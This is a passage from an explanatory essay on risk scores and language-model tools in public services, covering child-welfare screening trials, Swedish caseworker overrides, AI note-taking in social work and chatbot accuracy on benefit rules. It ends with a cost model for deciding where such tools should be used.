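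Like the scores in Allegheny and Douglas Counties, this one ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years. The chance of removal was below 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with child welfare, and workers could have looked up nearly all of this information themselves.

The researchers randomly assigned households to have a score or not, and households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

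Grimon and Mills then followed the children in statewide hospital records. They ignored the first 30 days after a report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. The records come from outside the child welfare agency, so a change in the agency's practices can't easily make children look safer than they are.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
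|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes, including the 21 percent fall in injuries, meets that standard on its own.

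The researchers also combined the six into a harm index that gives each kind of visit equal weight. The index fell by 0.050 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, a gap about nine times as large as the effect.

This is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a benefit. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not this way of combining them. When they counted distinct visits of these kinds, they found a 13 percent fall with a p-value of 0.10. They found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

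The most striking result is a drop in the worst outcomes. Without the score, about 1.5 percent of children ended up in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample on the harm index. The score reduced that share by 60 percent (p = 0.004). The researchers had not planned this comparison either.

### Better choices with the same number of investigations

Teams investigated about 30 percent of the children. The score did not raise that share, nor did it lead teams to investigate high-scoring children more often. An earlier draft reported that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children, but the researchers later found that this result came from including 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that didn't use the tool.

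Outcomes can still improve if teams choose different children with similar scores. Suppose a team can investigate only one of two children who both score 17. One has a long record, but the county finished investigating her family last month and found nothing new. The other child's mother has a new boyfriend who has started hitting him. If the score prompts the team to compare each family's past with the new report, it may choose the second child when it would otherwise have chosen the first. The team would then investigate the same share of children who score 17, but visit a child in more danger.

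Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. Those children later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had access to the score, though this result was borderline. Because the families were divided at random, this suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children those teams sent them to see, compared with 6 percent for teams without the score. The investigators did not normally know the score, so it probably did not make them look harder.

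Better selection helps children only if the investigations work. If the 70 percent of children whom teams dismissed were safer by 0.06 standard deviations, the other 30 percent must have started out in greater danger by about

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.06}{0.30} = 0.14$$

standard deviations. But the overall fall of 0.05 implies that these children ended up no worse than the children investigated without the score. The investigations, and whatever help followed them, would have had to prevent all of that extra harm. This is a lot to expect, although the estimates are so imprecise that the real figures may be less dramatic. Some dismissed families also received voluntary services or a visit from the police, which may have protected a few children, but the researchers found no significant change in the overall level of such help.

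The trial illustrates the difference between a child's risk and the benefit of investigating. Among children with a score of 20, the highest, 30 percent had already had an investigation in the previous year. For many of them, another investigation might have added little. Teams that declined to investigate a child with this score may therefore have understood it correctly.

### The benefit was in the complex cases

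Grimon and Mills used three signs of complexity. The first was an expression of doubt in the team's notes, such as "unclear", "unknown" or a question mark. The second was a discussion of at least 15 minutes, and the third was a hospital visit in the 180 days before the report, of a kind associated with maltreatment.

| Sign of complexity | Share of children | Effect without the sign | Difference when the sign is present (standard error) | Effect with the sign |
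|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt in the notes | 52% | 0.001 | −0.097 (0.049) | −0.096 |
| Discussion of 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.008 | −0.098 (0.053) | −0.106 |
| Recent relevant hospital visit | 16% | −0.001 | −0.314 (0.125) | −0.315 |

The effects are in standard deviations of the harm index, and a negative number means less harm. An effect of −0.315 therefore means that harm fell by 0.315 standard deviations, not by 31.5 percent. The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if its size is at least about twice its standard error. The result for doubt barely reaches that level, the one for long discussions just misses it, and the one for hospital visits easily exceeds it.

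By all three measures, nearly all of the benefit was in complex cases. If algorithms were useful only for simple decisions, we would expect the opposite. The result suggests that caseworkers who refuse to look at a score in complex cases could be giving up help where it is most useful. But the caseworkers never had to follow the score, so the result does not show that they should have deferred to it.

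The near-zero effects in simpler cases are uncertain. For reports that express no doubt, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.05, so the score could have helped as much there as it did on average. The estimate for children without a recent hospital visit is more precise, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.03.

The three signs measure different things and mostly pick out different children, as the correlations between them are weak (0.16 at most). The hospital visit is mainly a sign of danger. Teams also did not directly see medical histories, so they may not have known that some of these cases were unusual.

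Complex cases also tended to involve more harm. Among families without a score, children with a recent hospital visit had a harm index 0.55 standard deviations higher than other children. The gaps were 0.13 for long discussions and 0.09 for doubt. The score may have helped more in complex cases because there was more harm to prevent. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for the risk score, but that score didn't include the new allegation or the child's medical history, so the adjustment can't fully separate complexity from danger.

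A surprising score can itself cause doubt or a long discussion, but access to the score did not change how often either occurred. It could still have changed which reports teams had doubts about, for example by settling one team's doubts and giving another team new ones. The score could not have affected the hospital visits, because they happened before the report.

### How a score might free attention

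Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. This would help most when a report is hard to judge. If a caller reports an obvious and serious injury, the team doesn't need much attention to see that someone should visit.

The teams' notes offer some support. When teams had the score, they were more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.06) and to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.04), each by about 4 percentage points. Discussions did not become significantly shorter, so if the score saved time, teams seem to have spent it on other aspects of the case.

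The score might also have worked simply as a reminder. The screen listed every child in the report, which could prompt a team to discuss the siblings whatever the numbers were. For 11 percent of the children assigned to have a score, workers tried to look it up but found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as the ones assigned to have no score, which suggests that opening the tool wasn't enough. But the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number made teams think more about the family's history.

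When teams see the score may also matter. In this trial, they saw it while they were still deliberating. Douglas County's teams saw it after reaching a provisional decision, which they rarely changed. But the two studies measured different things, so timing may not explain why their results differ.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

Since the score predicted harm well, children might have been safer still if the county had simply investigated those with the highest scores. The researchers couldn't test this directly, because the county must follow legal rules on when to investigate, whatever the score. They instead used data on the children whose teams had no score to estimate the results of investigating the riskiest 30 percent.

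| | Rule would investigate | Rule would dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the harm that occurred | Assume that dismissing the child would have caused no extra harm |
| Team dismissed | Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred |

For the children in the bottom left cell, they estimated harm as

$$\max(y_i - R, H)$$

where $y_i$ is the child's observed harm, $R$ is the assumed benefit of an investigation and $H$ is the lowest possible value of the index, which represents no relevant hospital visits. They repeated the calculation for different values of $R$.

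The assumption in the top right cell strongly favours the algorithm, because under it the rule can cancel a team's investigation without making the child worse off. The rule therefore can't do worse than teams working without a score. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the rule for any benefit below one standard deviation, and about as well for larger ones. One standard deviation would be a very large benefit, about twice the gap between children who went into foster care and those who didn't.

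The difference between the rule and the teams with the score was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the algorithm probably outperformed the algorithm alone, and the generous assumptions make this plausible. But the calculation also assumes that an investigation reduces harm by the same amount for every child, as far as the index allows. If investigations help high-scoring children much more than others, the rule could do better than calculated. A model that also used the new allegation might do better.

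The researchers also asked whether the county should require an investigation above some score, as Allegheny County's software does by default. When teams couldn't see the score, children who scored 20 but whose cases they dismissed went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the figure was only about 0.1. Those teams had apparently already found most of the children such a rule would protect, so a mandate would mainly add investigations.

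Following the rule would also have meant investigating more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families than the teams did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for them. But access to the score seemed to lower the investigation rate for low-scoring Black children to roughly that of other low-scoring children. This finding is tentative because the sample included only about 170 Black children.

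### Does the result hold elsewhere?

The trial took place in one county, whose population is mostly white and richer than the national average. Its teams may have caught mistakes that a lone caseworker would miss. The teams also knew what information the score used and that they had information it lacked. A lone caseworker who sees an unexplained recommendation might benefit less, especially if her manager questions every override.

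A score also seems to have helped in a second randomised trial, but in a different way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at the highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Access also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

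Supervisors in Northampton County acted on high scores, while the Colorado teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. It is therefore hard to claim that scores protect children only when staff follow them, or only when staff depart from them. The studies also measured different outcomes. Fewer later reports could mean less abuse, but they could also partly reflect foster care placements, because a child in foster care is no longer at home for neighbours and teachers to worry about. Hospital records are less affected by this problem.

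### When Swedish caseworkers departed from the recommendation

The Colorado trial compared decisions made with and without a score, but it did not directly test whether caseworkers were right when they disagreed with the score. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examined that question for Sweden's public employment service, where software recommended that a jobseeker either search alone or join a programme.

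The study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting, and the office then assigned caseworkers to the meetings more or less at random. Cautious caseworkers therefore saw similar jobseekers to lenient ones, and those who often departed from the tool saw similar jobseekers to those who rarely did. If one group's jobseekers did worse, the difference probably came from the caseworkers' decisions.

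Caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation in about 13.5 percent of cases. The rate was 9 percent when the tool recommended that the jobseeker search alone and 54 percent when it recommended a programme. Some of these departures may not be real, because the data do not directly record what caseworkers chose. Rambjer often had to infer the choice from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months, so someone who found a job before the programme began could count as a departure even if the caseworker had followed the recommendation.

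The first test was whether caseworkers left the right people to search alone. Nobody can observe how a programme participant would have done without the programme, so Rambjer used the differences between caseworkers to estimate this. The most lenient caseworkers left up to 97 percent of their clients to search alone, so their clients' results come close to showing how a typical group would do without help. Rambjer extended the trend across caseworkers to a hypothetical one who sent nobody to a programme, and repeated this for jobseekers scoring above different thresholds.

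When caseworkers and the tool left the same share of people to search for work on their own, the people caseworkers chose were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find full-time work within six months than those the tool would have chosen. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the tool. Caseworkers' choices were still 0.5 points better than random, compared with 1.8 points for the tool.

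The tool was fairly easy to outperform. It classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification, and it relied heavily on data about jobseekers' postcodes. The agency had also made the tool's recommendations less accurate by changing the cut-off as people stayed unemployed for longer. Without that adjustment, the tool would have beaten random choice by 2.8 points.

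### Need and benefit are different

Caseworkers might have had a good reason to depart from the tool even if they predicted unemployment less well. The tool looked for people who needed help, whereas a caseworker might look for people whom a programme would help. Rambjer expresses the value of giving someone a place as

$$\alpha(1-y_0) + (1-\alpha)(y_1-y_0)$$

where $y_0$ is the chance of finding work alone, $y_1$ is the chance with the programme, and $\alpha$ is the weight that the agency puts on need.

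Suppose a programme would raise one jobseeker's chance of work from 20 to 25 percent and another's from 45 to 60 percent. The first is in greater need, but the second would gain three times as much. The first should get the place if $\alpha$ is above about 0.29, and otherwise the second should.

Caseworkers who departed from the tool more often had fewer clients in work, which suggests that they were not good at finding people like the second jobseeker. Compared with never departing, the average rate of departure reduced full-time employment after six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months the estimated loss was about 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant, but earnings over the 12 months were about 3 percent lower.

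Programmes often delay a return to work because people search less for jobs while they take part, so six months may be too soon to judge them. But the results were similar when Rambjer left out people who were still in a programme at the follow-up. The data do not cover enough time to show a benefit that takes several years to appear.

Caseworkers may also have had goals other than employment, such as equal access to programmes. The tool recommended programmes to 16 percent of immigrants and 7 percent of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap, mainly by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes. The extra places don't seem to have helped the people who got them, at least in the short run. Swedish-born jobseekers were then less likely to be in work after six months, while immigrants' employment did not clearly change.

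### Real broken legs and doubtful ones

Rambjer did not measure case complexity, so the study can't show whether departures worked better in complex cases than in simple ones. But caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance (coaching and help with applications), and these reasons allow a rough test of Meehl's argument. The table compares the job-finding rate of jobseekers whom caseworkers left to search alone with a benchmark of 55.6 percent, the estimated share of all jobseekers in the study who would find full-time work within six months without a programme.

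| Caseworker's reason | Jobseekers | Found full-time work, compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Has a high chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Gets help from an organisation funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

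A job that starts next month is much like a broken leg, because it is easy to verify, missing from the tool's data, and nearly decisive. Caseworkers who relied on this kind of information were usually right. When they relied on a general judgement that someone had good prospects, they also did better than chance, but by much less. This comparison is rough, because most people recommended for job search assistance had been unemployed for at least six months and may have had worse prospects than the average jobseeker.

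The worst results came when caseworkers gave way to clients who did not want the programme. Caseworkers could have insisted, and a client who still refused could have faced a benefit sanction. A refusal was definite information that the tool lacked, but it was not a sign that the client would find work alone. Some of these clients may have had anxiety or another problem that made a group course seem impossible. If so, leaving them to search alone was probably the wrong response.

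The agency's guidelines made people in the company and outside-help cases ineligible for programmes. A caseworker who followed the guidelines was not making a prediction, so counting these cases as errors of judgement would be unfair.

Rambjer found no difference in experience or pay between the caseworkers who outperformed the tool and those who didn't, but those who outperformed it departed from its recommendations less often. This fits Meehl's warning about finding too many exceptions, but it doesn't show that caseworkers should never override a tool or that the tool helped. Every caseworker in the Swedish study saw a recommendation, so nobody knows how they would have done without one. They also had less information to add than the Colorado teams. A Swedish caseworker had to use a remote meeting with a stranger to find out what the form had missed, while a Colorado team started with a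 caller's account of what had just happened to the child.

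## What changes when the tool is a language model?

The Colorado risk score relied mostly on old records, so the screening team had to combine it with the caller's account. A language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, can process that account directly. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, and the models produce new text in response to a user's input. Caseworkers use them to transcribe conversations, summarise files, look up benefit rules and draft letters.

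A language model's ability to read free text matters for hidden complexity because psychological difficulties often appear nowhere else in a record. The model might pick up a hint such as the Norwegian caseworker's note that a parent slept little at night, but it can't use judgements that caseworkers keep out of the file. A tool that records whole conversations has a different problem, since it captures remarks that a caseworker might have good reasons to leave out.

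A caseworker usually sees a risk score when she has a decision to make, and there may be a record if she overrides it. A language model's summary comes earlier, when she thinks she is only writing up her notes. Suppose the summary omits a jobseeker's remark about panic attacks, and she later refuses to excuse a missed interview. Her decision is consistent with the file, and she may never realise that the software influenced it. Researchers can't measure reliance on a summary by counting overrides, because a summary makes no recommendation.

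### From a home visit to an assessment

Many British councils use Magic Notes, a tool from the company Beam. According to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, the tool records a meeting and uses instructions agreed with the council to generate a transcript, a summary and suggested actions. Newcastle City Council requires staff to review the output and correct errors or omissions before pasting it into the case system. The notes then inform assessments and care plans.

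Suppose a social worker visits Maria, who cares for her disabled son. When the social worker asks how she is coping, Maria replies that some days she can't see the point any more. She pauses, laughs, and adds that she means all the forms. The social worker isn't sure that she does. This doubt could disappear or harden into fact at any stage:

| Stage | The doubt disappears | The doubt becomes a fact |
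|---|---|---|
| Recording | The microphone misses Maria's first sentence | The microphone misses the words about forms |
| Transcript | The text omits the pause | The text omits the laugh |
| Summary | "Maria finds the paperwork frustrating" | "Maria cannot see the point of going on" |
| Assessment | "No mental health concerns" | "Suicidal thoughts" |

An accurate note would include both of Maria's remarks and the social worker's intention to ask again. The tool can't supply the intention, because the social worker never voiced her doubt. She can add it herself if she remembers, but a colleague who takes over the case six months later won't be able to.

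A similar error appeared in a test of AI medical scribes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded the splint as applied.

Such errors may be more common in complex cases. Guillaud (2026), in *La transcription automatique en ses limites*, cites Charlotte Blease, a health care AI specialist at Uppsala University. Blease considers errors more likely when several people take part in a consultation, or when the patient has a complicated medical history or speaks limited English. Social workers often meet families in these circumstances.

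### What British social workers found

Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute evaluated Magic Notes with 91 staff in three English councils between April and September 2024, and interviewed 11 of them in depth. According to Community Care, staff thought the tool improved their direct work with clients, but its summaries contained inaccuracies and assumptions that sometimes took a long time to correct.

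Parker (2025) notes in *Transcribing trust* that newer models transcribe speech far more accurately than earlier ones. But a summary can add assumptions even when the transcript is accurate, so a perfect transcript of Maria's remarks could still produce either of the misleading summaries.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, later studied transcription tools in 17 local authorities. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that advises on social care law, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Imogen Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, reports that the social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic and that many said the tools gave them more time for people.

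The social workers had also caught serious mistakes, including gibberish in place of names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. These interviews can't provide an error rate, because they could describe only the mistakes they had noticed. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias might be harder to spot than a false statement. Each summary could look reasonable on its own, and the pattern would show only when someone compared hundreds.

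The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* case study gives the council's accuracy figure for Magic Notes as more than 96 percent, against a target of 85 percent. The figure's importance depends on what the remaining 4 percent contains. If accuracy was measured by word, an hour of conversation at 150 words a minute would include about 360 wrong words. If it was measured by statement, a summary with 50 statements would include two false ones. Either way, a misspelt street name would count as much as a false report of suicidal thoughts.

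### Six thousand case notes in Canada

A language model can also search a file for signs that a family is making progress. Moon, Tamura and colleagues tested this in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), working with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about staying involved with some families for too long. The agency supplied notes and plans for 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025. A typical plan lists activities such as anger management or mental health treatment.

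The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because it could run offline and keep the notes private. For each note, the model first wrote a summary, then answered whether the summary showed work on a planned activity. An omission in the summary could therefore lead to a wrong answer.

One researcher read all 6,031 notes from a sample of 100 families and consulted two colleagues at the agency about ambiguous ones. Compared with these human labels, the model made the following errors:

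| Length of case | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146 to 232 days | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233 to 387 days | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388 to 840 days | 38.2% | 13.4% |

A caseworker who reads only the notes that the model marks as relevant would care about the share of those notes that are actually irrelevant. The study's results imply that this share was about 21 percent in the shortest cases and 35 percent in the longest, where fewer notes were relevant.

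Moon and colleagues treat long cases as more complex, although a case can also last longer because a court is slow. In their longest cases, new problems often made the plan outdated. For example, a parent who was supposed to improve contact with a child might be under house arrest. The model tended to mark notes about such problems as relevant to the old plan. It also matched vague phrases too broadly, so almost any mention of support could count as progress towards a stronger "support system".

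One of the relevant notes the model missed concerned a client's mental health. A hospital had reported that the client was on a "Form 1", which doctors in Ontario use to have someone held for psychiatric assessment, and was now staying voluntarily. The family's plan included mental health treatment, but the model did not interpret the free-text note as relevant to it.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Current models are much stronger and would probably recognise the form, so these error rates are a poor guide to what an agency could achieve now. But a better model would not fix the causes of some of the errors. The researchers had deleted names to protect privacy, so the model could not easily tell which parent a note described.

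People also disagreed about the right answer, and a model can't reliably apply a standard that the agency hasn't settled. One plan called for separated parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating between them. A manager might not count this as work on the plan, because mediation was not the caseworker's job. It could also count, because caseworkers often help families beyond their formal duties.

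### Wrong answers to easy questions

Questions about benefit rules usually have a correct answer, which makes errors easier to measure. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, run between May and July 2025. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance.

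A control group of 31 participants worked without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and varied the share of correct ones from 53 to 100 percent. The control group got 49 percent of the questions right. The least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 percent correct) raised this score by 8 percentage points, and the most accurate (96 to 100 percent) raised it by 27.

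The effect of each suggestion depended heavily on how difficult the question was. The table gives caseworkers' accuracy on the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion. The last column is calculated from these figures, and estimates how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps at all:

| Question | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
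|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

If $u$ is accuracy without a suggestion, $c$ with a correct one and $w$ with a wrong one, a chatbot breaks even when its own accuracy is

$$q = \frac{u-w}{c-w}$$

A chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time would therefore make caseworkers worse at easy questions and much better at hard ones. This counts against the idea that tools belong in simple work, because caseworkers already do well there and have little to gain from a correct suggestion and a lot to lose from a wrong one. A chatbot will probably be more accurate on easy questions, but it needs that extra accuracy to avoid making caseworkers worse at them.

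The figures for easy questions are uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also classified difficulty by how well the control group did, so a question could count as easy partly because a few people guessed correctly.

Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They also failed to use much of the good advice. Even caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got only 65 percent of the hard questions right.

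Newer models outperform GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The results are still useful for predicting how people might respond to a better chatbot, because the researchers set the accuracy themselves, unless the better chatbot's mistakes are more convincing. Better models still make mistakes about food assistance. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which has 459 scenarios, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 76.9 percent. The benchmark's questions differ from those in the experiment, so the scores are not comparable.

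Vals AI found that accuracy fell when a question involved several interacting rules. On average, models scored 28.2 percent when they had to answer immediately, 32.7 percent when they could search the web, and 52.7 percent when they could ask follow-up questions. Learning more about the person helped much more than looking up the rules, so a question that seems simple may just be missing the fact that makes it complicated.

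Caseworkers may not use a chatbot much in daily work. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65 percent of those with access used the chatbot, with an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. Use was higher in offices that dealt with clients quickly than in those that managed cases over a long period. This fits the preference for algorithms in simple work, but the quicker offices may also have met more new clients and so had more questions.

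### Handing over paperwork or empathy

In *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients*, König and Weißmüller (2025) studied what would make civil servants willing to hand tasks such as comforting a distressed client to AI. Their experiment produced 3,000 observations from 300 German civil servants, who chose between options that differed in efficiency gains, the AI's capabilities, and the organisation's norms.

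Efficiency and norms had some influence, but the AI's ability to serve clients well mattered most. This suggests that staff's willingness to delegate emotional work depends partly on whether they think clients would benefit, much as German case managers' willingness to entrust counselling tasks to AI may depend on what they think of technology. An experiment like this can identify what makes delegation more attractive, but not whether staff would delegate. It also tells participants what the AI can do. In an office they would have to judge this for themselves, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles were very bad at that.

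*The taming of sociodigital anticipations* (2025) draws on interviews with 23 employees of Austria's public employment service, conducted between August and October 2023. They complained that existing computer systems left too little time for clients. One estimated that 80 percent of the work involved looking at the computer, CVs and reports, and another felt like "a living form field".

The caseworkers interviewed hoped that AI would take over documentation and routine tasks and give them more time to talk to people. They wanted to keep doing the counselling themselves and agreed that a human should make the final decision about a client's job or training. Some feared that staff under pressure would follow automated decisions blindly. Most also brought up the service's abandoned profiling tool, although the researcher had avoided mentioning it. Branch managers had nominated the interviewees,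 who may have been unusually interested in technology. Their answers were also about imagined systems.

Documentation and counselling overlap. If a client hesitates before saying she can work full time, noticing the hesitation is part of counselling. Whether it appears in the notes may determine which job the next counsellor offers her.

### Do staff check summaries less because they seem simple?

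Many people treat note-taking as administrative work. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* describes tools that companies design and market for tasks such as this. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025), a report for the regulator Social Work England, finds that AI has some potential for administrative support but is not yet reliable for predicting risk or making decisions. The Open University, by contrast, teaches that writing is much more than recording, because the points social workers choose to emphasise influence what happens to people.

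It is less clear that staff check summaries carelessly because the task seems simple. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, some social workers spent a few minutes checking and others spent hours. Parker concludes that nobody knows how much checking these tools need or how well current checks work. Those who spent only minutes may have thought the task was simple, or they may have had short transcripts or no time to do more.

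The chatbot experiment doesn't establish that caseworkers check suggestions less when a question is easy. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points on easy questions and only 9 on hard ones, but caseworkers had far more correct answers to lose on the easy questions. As a share of the answers they would otherwise have got right, the loss was about 60 percent on easy questions, 59 percent on medium ones and 41 percent on hard ones. Caseworkers with suggestions also spent about as long on each question as those without (a median of 37 seconds, compared with 38).

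Omissions are also harder to catch than false claims, however seriously staff take the task. A social worker will probably notice a claim that Maria has suicidal thoughts. But if the summary omits Maria's remark, the social worker would have to remember it or reread the transcript to be sure of finding the omission. At 250 words a minute, rereading an hour's conversation would take about 36 minutes and use up much of the time the tool saved.

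An office could measure this by having actors play clients in practice interviews, some routine and some complicated. It could then plant one false statement and one omission in each summary and count how many of these errors staff corrected.

The quality of these checks matters to the public too. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, presents a survey experiment that randomly assigned 1,127 carers to one of three scenarios, in which a social worker took notes by hand, used a Magic Notes summary after checking it, or used one without checking it. The carers were fairly happy with the tool if a person checked its output, but strongly disliked it being used unchecked. Their approval therefore depends on a check whose effectiveness is unknown.

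### What happens to the time saved

On 20 November 2026, the British government published its first AI guidance covering both children's and adult social care. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), it sets out principles for governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The department recommends using AI to transcribe and summarise notes, search complex case histories and identify gaps in support. Identifying gaps goes well beyond paperwork and resembles the task that the Canadian researchers found hard to define even for people.

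The announcement emphasises time savings. Its main example is a pilot in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63 percent, a result Swindon Borough Council had already reported in *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024). Writing up an assessment took one and a half hours instead of four. If the notes are as good as before, this is a clear benefit.

The pilot also cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. Some of the hour saved may have been typing time, which can be cut without harm. But caseworkers also learn things in conversation that the form doesn't cover, and a client may need 40 minutes before she feels able to mention her panic attacks.

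## Where in public services should these tools be used?

An office that saves an hour on each assessment has to decide which clients should get that hour, and which decisions can do with less of a caseworker's time. It could follow one of three rules. It could use decision-support tools only for simple types of decision, or only where mistakes are cheap and reversible. Or it could use them widely and give any case that proves complex an easy route to a full human assessment. The rules lead to different answers for some common uses:

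| Use | Simple decisions only | Cheap, reversible mistakes only | Wide use with a human route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a travel refund | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a benefit because a form is late | Yes | No | Yes, if the client can reach a caseworker before the payment stops |
| Suggesting which client to phone first | Perhaps not, since ranking clients takes judgement | Usually | Yes |
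| Showing a screening team a child's risk score | No | No | Yes |

### Only for simple types of decision

The reasons for limiting these tools to simple decisions are mostly practical. Public employees prefer automation for simple work, so an agency that starts there should meet less opposition. Simple decisions also tend to have a right answer. An auditor can recalculate 200 travel refunds by hand and count the software's mistakes, but can't do the same for 200 judgements about children's safety. The limit is also easy to enforce, because a manager can list the permitted types of decision in advance.

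A rule limiting these tools to simple decisions would keep them out of work where they may do the most good, since nearly all the benefit of the risk score in the Colorado trial came in complex cases. Because the rule sorts decisions by type, it could also treat some complex cases as simple.

### Nine thousand cases on a simple track

Suppose an office sends 9,000 cases a year down a simple track, where software recommends an outcome and a caseworker approves it within seconds. In 450 of them, or 5 percent, the client has a complication that the record doesn't show, such as severe anxiety. If the software gets all 450 wrong and the rest right, the office can truthfully report that the software is 95 percent accurate.

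The office could add a five-minute conversation to every case, which would take 750 hours. If caseworkers detect 60 percent of the complications this way, they find 270 and miss 180. If they also wrongly suspect a complication in 10 percent of the 8,550 ordinary cases, they send 855 of those clients to full assessment. Only 24 percent of the 1,125 full assessments would then concern a client with a complication.

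If a full assessment takes 90 minutes and always finds the complication, the office has these options:

| | Extra staff time | Complications found | Complications missed | Ordinary cases fully assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0 hours | 0 | 450 | 0 |
| Conversation in every case | About 2,440 hours | 270 | 180 | 855 |
| Full assessment in every case | 13,500 hours | 450 | 0 | 8,550 |

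With the conversations, the office spends about nine hours of staff time for each complication it finds, compared with 30 hours if it assesses everyone fully. The result depends heavily on how much clients will say in five minutes. If the conversation reveals only 30 percent of complications, the office misses 315 and spends almost 17 hours for each one it finds.

The office can't decide whether the conversations are worthwhile without knowing what a mistake would do to the client. It would be absurd to spend nine hours on them to correct a six-euro refund, but well worth it to keep a depressed client from losing her income. A rule based on how simple a decision is doesn't account for this harm.

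### Only where mistakes are cheap and reversible

If an agency decides where to use these tools by how much harm a mistake would do, it doesn't need to know in advance which cases are complex. A tool that suggests whom to phone first may underestimate a jobseeker's anxiety, but if the only result is that the call comes on Thursday instead of Monday, the caseworker can still discover the problem. The agency can also learn from such mistakes before it gives the tool more important work.

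The expected harm per case can be written as

$$h = e\,[\,r\,d\,t + (1-r)L\,]$$

where $e$ is the error rate, $r$ is the share of errors that someone corrects, $d$ is the harm per day until then, $t$ is the number of days it takes, and $L$ is the harm if nobody ever corrects the error.

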